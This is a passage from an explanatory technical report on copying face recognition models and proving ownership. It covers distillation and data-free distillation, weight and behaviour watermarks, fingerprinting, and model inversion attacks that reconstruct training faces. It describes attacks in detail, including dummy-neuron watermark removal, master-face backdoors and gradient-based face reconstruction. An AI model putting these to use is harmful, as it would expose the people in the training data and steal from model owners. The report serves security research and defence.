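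Mishra and Uikey tested their method with a 100-layer teacher and an 18-layer student, using 3.1 million photographs of 8,600 people. They compared it with several other methods. ShrinkTeaNet matches directions in the middle layers as well as in the final embedding. EC-KD matches intermediate features and encourages the student's filters to differ from each other. The table gives the share of genuine pairs accepted on IJB-C, at a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000, and accuracy on the AgeDB test.

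| What the student learned from the teacher | IJB-C | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identity labels only) | 91.27% | 93.37% |
| Class probabilities | 89.69% | 92.52% |
| Embeddings | 91.69% | 94.48% |
| Embeddings and middle layers (ShrinkTeaNet) | 92.18% | 94.00% |
| Intermediate features (EC-KD) | 91.25% | 93.28% |
| Embeddings and similarities between photographs | 92.46% | 94.82% |
| The teacher itself | 94.09% | 95.63% |

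On IJB-C, the best student closed about 42% of the gap between a student trained without a teacher and the teacher itself. Access to the internal activations showed no large benefit. ShrinkTeaNet did better than plain embedding matching on IJB-C but worse on AgeDB, and EC-KD did no better than training without a teacher. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activations. One likely reason for the lack of a large benefit is that the final embedding already contains everything the recognition system uses.

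All these students also learned from identity labels, as is normal when the aim is a good small model. Labels pull the student towards the correct answer even where the teacher is wrong, so someone who wanted a faithful copy would leave them out. Mishra and Uikey report that in some pairings the student became more accurate than its teacher, which makes it a less faithful copy.

A copier with a training checkpoint can also use the classification layer. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) includes an example from ordinary model development. The teacher is EdgeFace-S, a compact face model trained on sharp pictures, and the student has the same architecture but learns from low-resolution ones. The loss is

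$$L=L_{\text{CosFace}}+\lambda_e\|\hat z_s-\hat z_t\|^2+\lambda_w\|\hat W_s-\hat W_t\|^2$$

The first term is a margin loss on identity labels, similar to ArcFace's. The second pulls the student's normalised embeddings $\hat z_s$ towards the teacher's, and the third does the same for the columns of the classification layer. The constants $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_w$ weight the second and third terms. The student therefore learns the teacher's reference point for each training identity as well as its embeddings of particular photographs.

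### Distillation without the training photographs

Distillation needs many pictures, and someone who has taken only the model file does not have the ones it was trained on. Yin and colleagues showed in 2019 how to make substitutes from the file itself. Their method, DeepInversion, was an important early result in data-free distillation. It begins with images of random noise, chooses a class $y$ for each, and changes the pixels to minimise

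$$L(\hat x,y)+R_{\text{prior}}(\hat x)+\alpha\sum_{l}\Big(\|\mu_l(\hat x)-\mu_l\|+\|\sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\sigma_l^2\|\Big)$$

The first term is small when the teacher assigns the images $\hat x$ to their chosen classes. The second discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels and extreme pixel values. The sum compares the mean and variance of the signals in each layer $l$ with the averages $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ that the batch-normalisation layers stored during training. This pushes the new images to affect every layer as the training images did on average.

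Most of the gain in the student's accuracy came from the stored averages. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Yin and colleagues taught a student from a teacher that was 92.34% accurate. Images made with the first term alone gave a student with 13.55% accuracy, little better than guessing. Adding the second term raised this to 36.59%, and adding the stored averages raised it to 84.16%. When the method was extended to search for images on which teacher and student disagreed, the student reached 90.78%.

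On the much harder ImageNet collection, 140,000 synthetic images were enough to train a 50-layer student to 73.8% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 77.26%. The basic method would have needed about 2,800 hours on one graphics processor to make 215,000 such images, but starting at low resolution cut this to about 260 hours.

A face backbone without its classification layer has no classes, so it cannot supply the first term, but it still has the stored averages. An image generator is an easier source of face pictures. *SynthDistill* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2023) used StyleGAN to generate faces and trained a student to reproduce an ArcFace teacher's embeddings of them. The distillation needed no identity labels or real photographs, although StyleGAN had learned from real faces.

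Their method also trains the student more on the kinds of face where it agrees poorly with the teacher. After each batch, the method makes a new latent code $w'=w+c\,s\,n$ from each old code $w$, where $n$ is random noise, $c$ is a constant and $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the teacher and student agreed. The new face is therefore similar to the old one if they agreed badly and quite different if they agreed well.

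The teacher had 65.2 million parameters and the largest student 5.6 million. Training used about 34 million generated faces and a single consumer graphics card. On LFW, the student's accuracy was 99.52% and the teacher's was 99.77%. On CFP-FP, which tests matching frontal photographs with profiles, the student's was 90.89% and the teacher's was 96.27%. The same small network reached 95.09% on CFP-FP when the researchers trained it on 4.2 million labelled real photographs, so its size does not explain most of the loss. Perhaps the generator made too few convincing profiles.

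*SynthDistill* uses only the teacher's embeddings, so it would also work for someone with black-box access to them. *Can't Steal?* (2022), a study of attacks on image encoders, found encoders easier to steal than classifiers because an embedding carries more information than a label or a list of class probabilities. More recent work has reduced the advantage of having the parameters. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) makes synthetic images using only a classifier's raw output scores and reports results comparable with those of methods that use the teacher's parameters. *CAE-DFKD* (2025) presents a data-free method that works on embeddings and aims to produce students whose representations are useful for new tasks. That aim is relevant to face recognition, where the model has to handle people who weren't in its training data, but the paper's results are for general image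 tasks.

Having the parameters helps distillation mainly in practical ways. The copier can query the teacher without limits or fees, initialize a student of the same architecture with the teacher's weights, and use the stored averages when no suitable pictures are available.

### How closely copied face models agree with the originals

The often-cited figure of 95% for stolen face models comes from Guan and colleagues, who copied an emotion recognition model on KDEF using only the labels it returned. The figure is the copy's accuracy divided by the original's, not the rate at which the two agreed. The original classified 86.19% of the pictures correctly, so the copy classified about 82% correctly. A separate network that Guan and colleagues trained for comparison, with no connection to the original, reached 82.67%, or 96% of the original's accuracy. The 95% figure is therefore no evidence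 that the copy behaved like the original, and it has no bearing on white-box copying of a model that identifies people.

In the same paper, the researchers copied face verification models by white-box distillation. They trained the original on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M and the copies on CASIA-WebFace. They measured how well their method could detect the copies but did not report how often the copies agreed with the original.

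Published accuracies put limits on fidelity. Verification has only two possible answers, so two models disagree on a pair exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the teacher is wrong on a share $a$ of the pairs and the student on a share $b$, they disagree on at least $|a-b|$ and at most $a+b$ of the pairs. For the *SynthDistill* student, agreement is therefore between 99.3% and 99.8% on LFW. On CFP-FP it is between 87.2% and 94.6%, so the student disagreed with its teacher on at least one pair in 19.

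High agreement on an easy test is weak evidence that one model is a copy of another. The student that Mishra and Uikey trained without a teacher was wrong on 0.58% of the LFW pairs, and the teacher was wrong on 0.32%. The two must therefore have agreed on at least 99.1% of the pairs, although neither was a copy of the other. More informative measures would be how similar the two models' embeddings of new photographs are, or how often the models agree on pairs that the teacher gets wrong.

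### What a copy gives its holder

Someone with an exact copy of the model can enrol new people, run the system without paying the vendor, and match new photographs against the original system's templates if those have leaked too. Because the copy gives full white-box access, its holder can also privately develop attacks on the original, such as pictures altered to fool it. Oliynyk and colleagues list such attacks among the main motives for stealing a model when the attacker has only black-box access.

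A distilled student is less useful to the copier than the original file. It can recognise strangers, usually somewhat less accurately, and how well it works with old templates depends on how closely its embeddings match the teacher's. If the copier trained it from scratch on generated faces, its batch-normalisation averages describe those faces and not the teacher's training photographs. It also has no classification layer for the teacher's training identities unless the copier transferred one. The original file is therefore more useful for reconstructing the training faces.

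Neither kind of copy includes the training photographs, the enrolled gallery or, usually, the liveness check. Without the photographs, the copier cannot train an improved version as the owner can. The copier also has to choose a decision threshold, but a few thousand test pairs are enough for that. A copy has no licence, so a company that builds a product on it is relying on the owner not to recognise the model.

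## Proving that a face recognition model is a copy

Encryption and secure hardware protect a model only until its parameters leak. The owner cannot recall a leaked file, so the main defence left is to recognise copies and take legal action against the people who use them. This works best against a company that sells a product built on the copy, because the owner can buy the product and test it. It does little to stop someone who keeps the file private and uses it to reconstruct faces.

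Evidence that a model is a copy can come from a watermark, a mark that the owner puts into the model so that copies have it too. It can also come from a fingerprint, a pattern in the model's ordinary behaviour that unrelated models do not share.

### What the evidence has to show

A useful test must rarely flag models that other developers built independently. This is hard in face recognition because many developers train the same kinds of residual network on the same public photographs. When an owner tests many products, even a low error rate can make most accusations false. Suppose 2 of 300 products contain a copy, and the test catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The owner would then make two correct accusations and about three false ones.

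The test also has to work on copies that a thief has fine-tuned, pruned or distilled, and with only the access the owner has. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the dispute researchers expect, in which the owner first collects evidence by sending inputs to the suspect system, then gets access to its parameters through law enforcement. Even the first step can be hard with a face recognition product, because many systems output only "same" or "different" and a working liveness check will reject stored photographs.

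### A mark in the weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first watermark for neural networks, which hides a string of $T$ bits in one convolutional layer. The owner averages the layer's filters, which gives a list $w$ of $M$ numbers, and draws a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers with $T$ rows and $M$ columns. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies row $j$ of $X$ by $w$, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

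Suppose $w$ had only three numbers, (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), and one row of the matrix were (1, 2, −1). The sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1 there, training has to move the weights slightly until the sum is positive. An extra term in the training loss does this:

$$E(w)=E_0(w)-\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big(b_j\log y_j+(1-b_j)\log(1-y_j)\Big),\qquad y_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i}X_{ji}w_i\Big)$$

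$E_0$ is the ordinary loss, $b_j$ is the intended bit, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\lambda$, 0.01 in these experiments, keeps the mark from dominating the training.

Uchida and colleagues tested the method on a residual network that classifies small pictures of objects. A 256-bit mark in a list of 576 numbers barely changed the error rate, which was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. Neither fine-tuning the network nor pruning 65% of the marked layer's weights caused any bit errors, but pruning 80% caused two. Writing a readable mark directly into a finished network raised the error rate to 10.57%. But an owner can add a mark to a finished network by training it further, even without labels. A vendor could therefore give each customer a differently marked version and later work out whose copy had leaked.

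The main advantage of this mark is that the owner can calculate the risk of a false accusation. If the matrix is drawn at random, each bit read from an unrelated model is like a coin toss. On average, 128 of the 256 bits will match, with a standard deviation of 8, and the chance of 200 or more matches is below one in a billion billion.

This calculation is valid only if the owner chose the matrix and the message before seeing the suspect model. Anyone who has a model's weights can find a matrix that extracts any message from them. An owner should therefore deposit both the matrix and the message with a third party when releasing the model.

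A thief who knows the method can train a second mark into the same layer. In Uchida and colleagues' preliminary tests, this caused errors in 30.9% of the original bits in an early layer but only 0.4% in a late one. Even in the early layer, about 177 bits still matched, a match that would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tries. The copy would contain both marks, and the owner could show an older version that contains only the first.

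MPAI, a standards organisation, has written out the procedure for general use. Like Uchida and colleagues, it measures damage to the mark by the bit error rate, the share of the mark's bits that are read incorrectly.

### Dummy neurons

Uchida and colleagues warned in 2017 that someone might defeat their watermark by changing the network's structure without changing its function. Yan and colleagues did this in a 2023 USENIX Security paper by adding dummy neurons, which leave every output of the network unchanged.

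The simplest kind of added neuron has outgoing weights of zero, so nothing it computes reaches the next layer, but the zeros also make it easy to spot. A stealthier version adds a group of neurons that have the same incoming weights and cancel each other out, for example with outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Another splits a real neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.6 into two neurons with the same incoming weights as the original and outgoing weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The attacker then shuffles the neurons and rescales their weights, which also leaves the outputs unchanged. The attack needs no training, photographs or knowledge of the watermark.

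The owner's matrix no longer fits the network. If the layer before the marked one grows from 64 channels to 77, the list $w$ grows from 576 numbers to 693, but the matrix still has 576 columns. Yan and colleagues adjusted the sizes to help the verification, but it still failed. They attacked nine published schemes for marking weights or internal signals, and the bit error rates rose to around 50%, the level expected from random guessing. In one network, the hidden text "this is my signature" came out as meaningless symbols after the attack, and the network's accuracy did not change.

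Yan and colleagues removed the dummy neurons by merging all neurons whose incoming weights were proportional to each other, but the bit error rates stayed between 52% and 62% because the original scale of the weights was still unknown. They expected that an owner who still had the original model could work out the scale and recover the mark.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) carried out this repair in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* They run test inputs through the suspect network to find channels that are always silent, cancel out or duplicate each other. Their tool, CANON, merges or removes these channels and adjusts every later layer that uses their signals. It then checks whether the cleaned weights match the owner's original, apart from the order and scale of the channels. CANON restored the marks of all nine schemes in four kinds of network,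 including a small residual network, usually in well under a minute. It made no structural changes to unattacked residual networks.

Jiang and colleagues write that CANON does not require the original model, but their results support this for only one of the nine schemes. When they scored the marks without relying on the match to the original, the other eight, including Uchida's, mostly stayed close to the 50% agreement expected by chance. Needing the original is a modest limitation in practice, because a vendor will normally have its own model, but it makes the watermark less important. If the suspect's weights match the original after the shuffling and rescaling are undone, that match is itself strong evidence of copying.

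The attacks in these experiments also left the network's function unchanged. If a thief added dummy neurons and then fine-tuned the whole network, the duplicates would no longer be exact, which would presumably make them harder for CANON to recognise.

### A mark in behaviour

Marks in the weights do not survive distillation, because a student trained from scratch never had the owner's weights. A mark that survives distillation has to be in the model's behavior, so the owner can also check for it without access to the suspected copy's parameters.

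The usual method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which someone trains a network to misbehave on inputs that contain a secret trigger. The owner of a classifier might stamp the word "TEST" on some pictures, label them all "eagle" and mix them into the training data. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, write the training objective as

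$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{D_W}\big[L(f_\theta(x_w),y_w)\big]$$

where $D$ is the ordinary training data and $D_W$ the secret set of trigger pictures $x_w$ with their chosen labels $y_w$. The owner later sends the trigger pictures to a suspect model and counts how often it outputs the chosen label.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation as a Watermark*, point out two serious weaknesses of backdoor watermarks. The backdoor is a security hole that someone else may find and exploit. The evidence is also ambiguous, because every network misclassifies some pictures and a dishonest claimant can present a few of these as secret triggers. Shao and colleagues therefore leave the predictions correct and put the mark in how the model reacts when parts of a picture are covered. The verifier covers different parts of a trigger picture, records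 how the predictions change and calculates how much each part contributed. The signs of these contributions encode the bits of the mark. They tested this on image classification and text generation, where the model outputs probabilities. A face recognition model that outputs only yes or no reveals much less.

### The master face

A face verifier only decides whether two photographs show the same person. It doesn't output a class label such as "eagle", so a backdoor in it has to be a relation between two faces.

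*MasterFace Watermarking for IPR Protection of Siamese Network for Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) describes a watermark for networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. A Siamese network runs both photographs through the same layers and compares the results. The owner picks a key identity, the master face, and trains the network to output "same" whenever either photograph shows it. To test a suspect system, the owner pairs the master face with photographs of other people and checks whether the system accepts them as matches. If a system without the watermark accepts one impostor in 10,000 and these errors are independent, it would accept three strangers in a row once in a trillion tries. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some faces resemble many others, so the owner should also try the master face on unrelated models.

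Why the mark has to change decisions follows from a limit that Hu and colleagues proved for models that output only a label:

$$I(\hat Y;Y_w\mid Y_{\text{sem}})\le \log C-I(\hat Y;Y_{\text{sem}})$$

$C$ is the number of possible outputs. The last term measures how much an output reveals about the correct answer, and the left side measures how much more it can reveal about the mark. A verifier has two possible outputs, so $\log C$ is one bit. If it is always right on an equal mix of matching and non-matching pairs, the whole bit is used to give the correct answer, and the output can reveal nothing more about a mark. The master face can still reveal a mark because it forces wrong answers for one person, whom ordinary users will hardly ever meet.

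Guo and colleagues report that the mark is robust to pruning, quantisation and retraining, and even to transfer learning, in which the network is retrained for a different task. But the mark is also a backdoor, and anyone who learns which face triggers it can pass as any enrolled person. The same researchers had already presented the mechanism as an attack in *A Master Key backdoor for universal impersonation attack against DNN-based face verification* (2021), where it worked with as little as 1% of the training data poisoned. In the first test, the owner sends the trigger face to whoever runs the suspect system, and every legitimate customer is using a product with the same backdoor. For a system that unlocks phones or opens border gates, this seems too great a security risk to accept for proof of ownership.

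Someone who has only the backbone may also use it for a task the owner did not foresee. *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning* (2022) addresses this problem for general image encoders. The owner marks the encoder without knowing the later task, and classifiers built on it should give unusual outputs for the owner's secret pictures.

### Marks that survive distillation

Distillation is the hardest test for a backdoor mark. A student learns from ordinary inputs, which do not contain the trigger, so it may never learn the secret behaviour. In the 2026 version of their paper, Hu and colleagues compared older marks on small pictures of objects. They set each detection threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models. A mark made from abstract pictures identified 20% of distilled copies, and one made from logos identified 10%. EWE, which ties the mark to the features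 the network uses for its main task, identified 80% but lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 91.5%. MEA-Defender identified all of them but lowered accuracy to 76.9%.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTracer*, explain why the owner's mark fails to carry over to student models. A large network can learn its main task and an unusual trigger with separate groups of neurons, and a thief's queries activate only the first group. They therefore make each trigger from ordinary pictures, combining four shrunken ones from four carefully chosen classes. The owner labels the result with the class an unmarked model would be least likely to choose, and an extra loss term pulls the trigger pictures towards ordinary members of that class. The owner then trains a trial copy and keeps only the triggers that work on both the original and the trial copy but not on an unmarked model.

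Stolen models gave the chosen label for 31.5% to 100% of the trigger pictures, depending on the dataset and the attack, while unmarked models gave it for none. All the stolen models were above the 20% threshold that Yang and colleagues had set. But some of these copies were almost useless. The one with the 31.5% result classified only 14% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 51% for the original. Good copies are more relevant. The most accurate copy on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 was 75.9% accurate and gave the chosen label for 98.75% of the triggers.

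Hu and colleagues put their own mark, TOPMark, in the probabilities a classifier assigns to its top few classes instead of in the top label alone. It identified 99.5% of copies on average and reduced accuracy by at most 0.3%. *ComMark* (2025) uses compressed images as triggers and tests them against three extraction attacks. Watermarks for language models have had similar trouble surviving distillation. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a key challenge and places its mark in parts of the model's internal signals that should stay stable when a student model learns the task.

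These methods do not transfer directly to a face verifier, which has no classes and may not output a score. The master face is probably vulnerable to distillation for the reason Yang and colleagues give. A copier who trains a student on ordinary faces will not show it the master face, and the student can learn to compare faces well without the backdoor.

### Fingerprinting by sample correlation

With a fingerprint, the owner doesn't have to add a backdoor or anything else to the model. Guan and colleagues designed SAC-JC, a fingerprint for face models that requires only the suspected copy's outputs. It relies on the idea that two pictures with similar outputs from the original model should also have similar outputs from a copy, even if the copy's outputs differ from the original's.

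The owner runs $n$ pictures through a model and gets the outputs $o_1,\dots,o_n$. In the correlation matrix $C$, the entry $C_{i,j}$ is the cosine similarity of outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$. The owner makes one matrix for the original and one for the suspect and takes the average difference between their entries:

$$\text{Distance}=\frac{\|C_{\text{suspect}}-C_{\text{source}}\|_1}{n^2}$$

If the distance is at or below a threshold $d$, the test flags the suspect as a copy.

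Clear photographs make poor test inputs because even unrelated models mostly agree on them. Guan and colleagues therefore degrade the pictures so that the models make mistakes, which depend more on the particular model than correct answers do. They tried 14 kinds of degradation, and JPEG compression separated copies from unrelated models best. JPEG-compressed pictures also don't look suspicious, because they are so common.

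A face verifier that outputs only "same" or "different" gives no list of numbers to correlate, so the method builds one. For each target picture, the owner collects 50 reference pictures of the same person. The owner compresses only the target, compares it with each reference picture, and writes 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". This list of 50 ones and zeros replaces the output $o_i$.

Suppose there were only two targets with four reference pictures each. The original gives (1, 1, 0, 1) for the first target and (1, 0, 0, 1) for the second, which have a cosine similarity of 0.82. The suspect gives (1, 1, 0, 1) for both, a similarity of 1. The two similarity matrices differ by 0.18 in two of their four entries, so the distance is about 0.09. A real test with 50 targets and 50 reference pictures each would require 2,500 comparisons from the suspect system.

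### How well SAC-JC recognises copied verifiers

The table gives results for face verification. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen copy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The F1 score, computed at one fixed threshold, combines the share of copies caught with the share of accused models that are copies.

| Type of copy | AUC, clear photographs | AUC, JPEG-compressed | F1, JPEG-compressed |
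|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned, last layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distilled | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Adversarially trained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An adversarially trained copy is one that the thief has trained further on deliberately altered pictures, which defeats many other fingerprints. Compression made a big difference only for distilled copies, for which clear photographs were close to useless. Distilled copies are still the hardest to detect. The threshold was the same for every type of copy, and the F1 scores of 1.00 imply that it flagged no unrelated models, so the score of 0.81 means that it caught about 68% of the distilled copies.

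Another fingerprint, CAE, did better on distilled verifiers, with an AUC of 0.99 and an F1 score of 0.93. It uses pictures altered so that a model and its copies make the same mistakes on them while unrelated models do not. But its AUC was 0.00 for adversarially trained copies, meaning that every one of them scored as less likely to be a copy than every unrelated model. An owner who doesn't know how a thief made the copy would benefit from running both tests.

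The false accusation rate is much less certain than it is for Uchida's mark. Guan and colleagues set the threshold at the smallest distance they found among only four unrelated models. A fifth model from the same pool would have a one in five chance of being closer to the original than those four, in which case the test would flag it. Even if 20 unrelated models produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be nearly 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 models, and training that many face backbones would be very expensive. The paper's tiny p-values show that copies and unrelated models have different average distances, but they don't measure the chance that a particular suspect is innocent.

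Dummy neurons have no effect on SAC-JC because they leave every output unchanged, so the distance between the original and the altered copy is exactly zero. The distance is also zero for a copy that rotates all its embeddings. Dummy neurons do affect some other fingerprints. Yan and colleagues also tested DeepJudge, which compares models partly by their internal signals, and two of the three kinds of dummy neuron pushed all four of its internal measures past their thresholds.

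A thief could attack SAC-JC more effectively by fine-tuning the copy to treat compressed photographs like clear ones, which would remove many of the mistakes that the fingerprint depends on. None of the five types of copy in the table involved such an adaptive attack, so the results may overstate how well SAC-JC detects copies made by a thief who has read the paper.

### What a court would still have to decide

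A positive test is evidence that two models are related, but it may not show which came first. The SAC-JC distance is the same if the two models are swapped, so a thief could run the test and accuse the owner. Dated training records, or a watermark deposited before the model's release, would help establish the order.

Two models may also be related because both come from a third. Developers often start from public backbones, and two companies that fine-tuned the same one could have very similar models without either copying the other. A fingerprint could easily flag this as theft. A watermark that one company added during its own fine-tuning would not be in the other's model, so it is better evidence of copying here.

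The owner also has to show that the test is sound. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a paper on image generators, sets a reasonable standard. The claimant fixes a threshold for a stated false accusation rate before testing the suspect model, compares that model with reference models, and relies on many samples together instead of a few striking ones. Hu and colleagues add that the verification procedure should have no adjustable parameters, since a claimant could tune them to get the desired result. For face models, the reference models should include some that other people trained with the same architecture on the same public photographs, because these are the independent models that a test is most likely to mistake for copies.

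Even a sound test does not settle the legal questions. A company with a copy may have had a licence or bought the model in good faith from a contractor. A judge would also have to decide whether the law protects a model's weights, and whether training a student model on another model's outputs counts as copying. The answers may differ between countries and will often depend on the contract.

Research on these methods consists of laboratory experiments. None of the studies above describes a real dispute in which the owner of a face recognition model relied on a watermark or fingerprint, although court records may contain cases that researchers have not written about.

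## What counts as reconstructing a training face

A face recognition model's parameters can also reveal what the people in its training data look like. Researchers use "reconstruction" for results ranging from a blurred picture that vaguely resembles someone to a near-perfect copy of a photograph. These results expose different information and require different things of the model, so claims of reconstruction are hard to judge without exact definitions.

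### A recognisable face or an actual photograph

An inversion attack takes a target model $T$ and one of its training identities $y$, and computes a picture $\hat x$. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the search that most recent attacks use as

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\big[-\log P_T(y\mid G(w))+\lambda L_{\text{prior}}(w)\big]$$

$G$ is a generator that makes a picture from the latent code $w$, and the reconstruction is $\hat x=G(w^*)$. The first term is small when the target model assigns the picture to person $y$ with high confidence. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is small when the picture looks like a plausible face.

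This formula describes what the attacker computes, but a low value doesn't guarantee success, because the model may be confident about a picture that looks nothing like the person. Ho and colleagues therefore refer to an oracle, an ideal judge of who is in a picture. If $h(x)$ is the judge's answer and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the person's training photographs, there are two possible standards:

$$\text{representative face: } h(\hat x)=y\qquad\qquad\text{exact recovery: } d(\hat x,x_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } i$$

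Here $d$ measures how much two pictures differ, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. A picture of the right person with a new expression and haircut counts as a representative face but not as exact recovery. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction and uses "model inversion" only for attacks that produce representatives of a class.

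Both kinds of recovery differ from template inversion and membership inference in what the attacker starts with and ends with.

| Attack | The attacker starts with | The attacker ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion to a representative face | The model and the label of a training identity | A picture that looks like that person |
| Exact recovery | The model's parameters | One or more training photographs |
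| Template inversion | A stored embedding and access to a backbone | A picture of whoever the embedding belongs to |
| Membership inference | The model and a photograph or person to check | A yes or no |

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) gives the standard definition of membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. Attackers can try this even on a bare backbone, using its batch-normalisation averages.

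Other authors categorize these attacks differently. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) uses "inversion" for a second network that turns a model's prediction values back into its inputs, whether or not those inputs were training data, which is closer to template inversion. Wang and Luan list training data extraction separately from inversion.

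### Four hard cases

An average of someone's photographs is a representative face if people can recognise the person in it. They often can, because averaging aligned photographs mostly blurs out lighting and expression. The average isn't an exact recovery, since it matches none of the photographs. It may harm the person's privacy as much as a real photograph would, although it doesn't reveal where they were or who was standing next to them.

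A lookalike does not count as a reconstruction, even if the model accepts it. In the notation above, $T(\hat x)=y$ but $h(\hat x)\ne y$. Ho and colleagues point out that such pictures meet the formal definition of a Type I adversarial example, an input that differs greatly from the original but gets the same answer from the model. The picture might still unlock the person's phone. It could also harm a stranger who resembles it, if someone mistook it for a real likeness. Lookalikes also make attacks hard to score, because an automatic evaluator may accept them too.

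The parameters contain no information about someone who is enrolled in a system but absent from the training data. If an attacker reconstructs that person's face from a leaked template, the information comes from the template, and the model only helps to decode it.

Famous faces are the most awkward case. Suppose the attacker's generator was trained on web photographs that included a well-known actor, and the target model's training data included the same actor. The attack may produce an excellent likeness, but most of the detail could have come from the generator, with the target model only steering the search towards a face that the generator could already make. This is a success by the definition above, because the picture shows the right person, but it is weak evidence that the target model leaks faces. The attacker has mainly learned from the model that a certain output belongs to this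 actor, which is closer to membership inference. A researcher could find out how much the model contributed by repeating the attack with a generator that was not trained on pictures of the actor.

### The 2015 attack on face recognition

The name "model inversion" comes from a 2014 study by Fredrikson and others of a model that suggests doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Someone who knew a patient's dose and medical history could try each possible value of a genetic marker and see which fitted best. Trying every possible value is infeasible for a photograph with thousands of pixels.

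Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the exhaustive search with gradient descent. Their attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the model's labels, and wants a picture. The cost of a candidate picture $x$ is

$$c(x)=1-\tilde f_{y}(x)$$

where $\tilde f_y(x)$ is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the picture shows person $y$. The search starts from a black picture and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the cost:

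$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,\nabla c(x_t)$$

The search runs for at most 5,000 steps and stops early if 100 steps bring no improvement. The paper also gives a stopping threshold of 0.99 for the cost. Taken literally, this would end many searches almost at once, because a model that assigns equal probability to 40 people already has a cost of 0.975. The intended threshold is presumably a confidence of 99%.

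The photographs came from the AT&T face database, which has ten black-and-white pictures of each of 40 people. Seven pictures per person went into training and three into a validation set. Each picture had about 10,300 pixels. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked three types of model:

- Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and gives each person one weight per pixel. It misclassified 7.5% of the validation pictures.
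- A multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 3,000 units, which misclassified 4.2%.
- A stacked denoising autoencoder, whose hidden layers of 1,000 and 300 units first learn to compress and restore pictures. It misclassified 3.3%.

For the autoencoder, the attack searched over the signals in the first hidden layer instead of the pixels. After each step, it decoded these signals into a picture, denoised and sharpened the picture, and encoded it again. Reconstruction took an average of 1.4 seconds for softmax regression, 22 minutes for the perceptron and 12 minutes for the autoencoder.

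The researchers hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the reconstructions. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not there. The right person was among the five in 80% of the trials. The photographs came from the validation set, so the test measured whether workers could recognise the person, not whether the reconstruction matched a training picture.

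With softmax regression, 75% of the answers were correct overall, and workers identified the person up to 87% of the time when the line-up included the right photograph. Guessing among six answers would be right about 17% of the time. Reconstructions from the other two models did worse, but still at least twice as well as guessing. The paper's best-known figure, close to 95%, is for "skilled" workers, those who had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. Choosing workers by their accuracy on this kind of task raises the figure. Picking someone from a line-up of five is also much easier than finding a stranger among thousands.

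The researchers also tried a black-box version, which estimates each gradient with about 20,000 queries. It took about a minute for softmax regression but would have needed 50 to 80 days to reconstruct one face from either of the other models. Rounding the reported confidence to the nearest 0.05 stopped this attack. The researchers saw no obvious similar defense against an attacker who has the parameters.

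### Why it worked so well on the simplest model

In softmax regression, the weights for each person are themselves a picture, with one number per pixel. Each training step adds photographs of person $y$ to that person's weights $W_y$ and subtracts photographs of everyone else:

$$\Delta W_y=\eta\sum_i\big(\mathbb 1[y_i=y]-p_y(x_i)\big)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $p_y(x_i)$ is the model's current confidence that photograph $x_i$ shows person $y$, and the bracket is 1 for that person's own photographs and 0 for the rest. If training starts with all weights at zero and uses all 280 photographs at once, every confidence is initially 1/40. The seven photographs of person $y$ are then each multiplied by +0.975 and the other 273 by −0.025. These coefficients sum to +6.825 and −6.825, so after one step the weights are proportional to the person's average photograph minus the average photograph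 of everyone else.

The attack reads this picture back out. The slope of the confidence with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x\,p_y=p_y\Big(W_y-\sum_j p_jW_j\Big)$$

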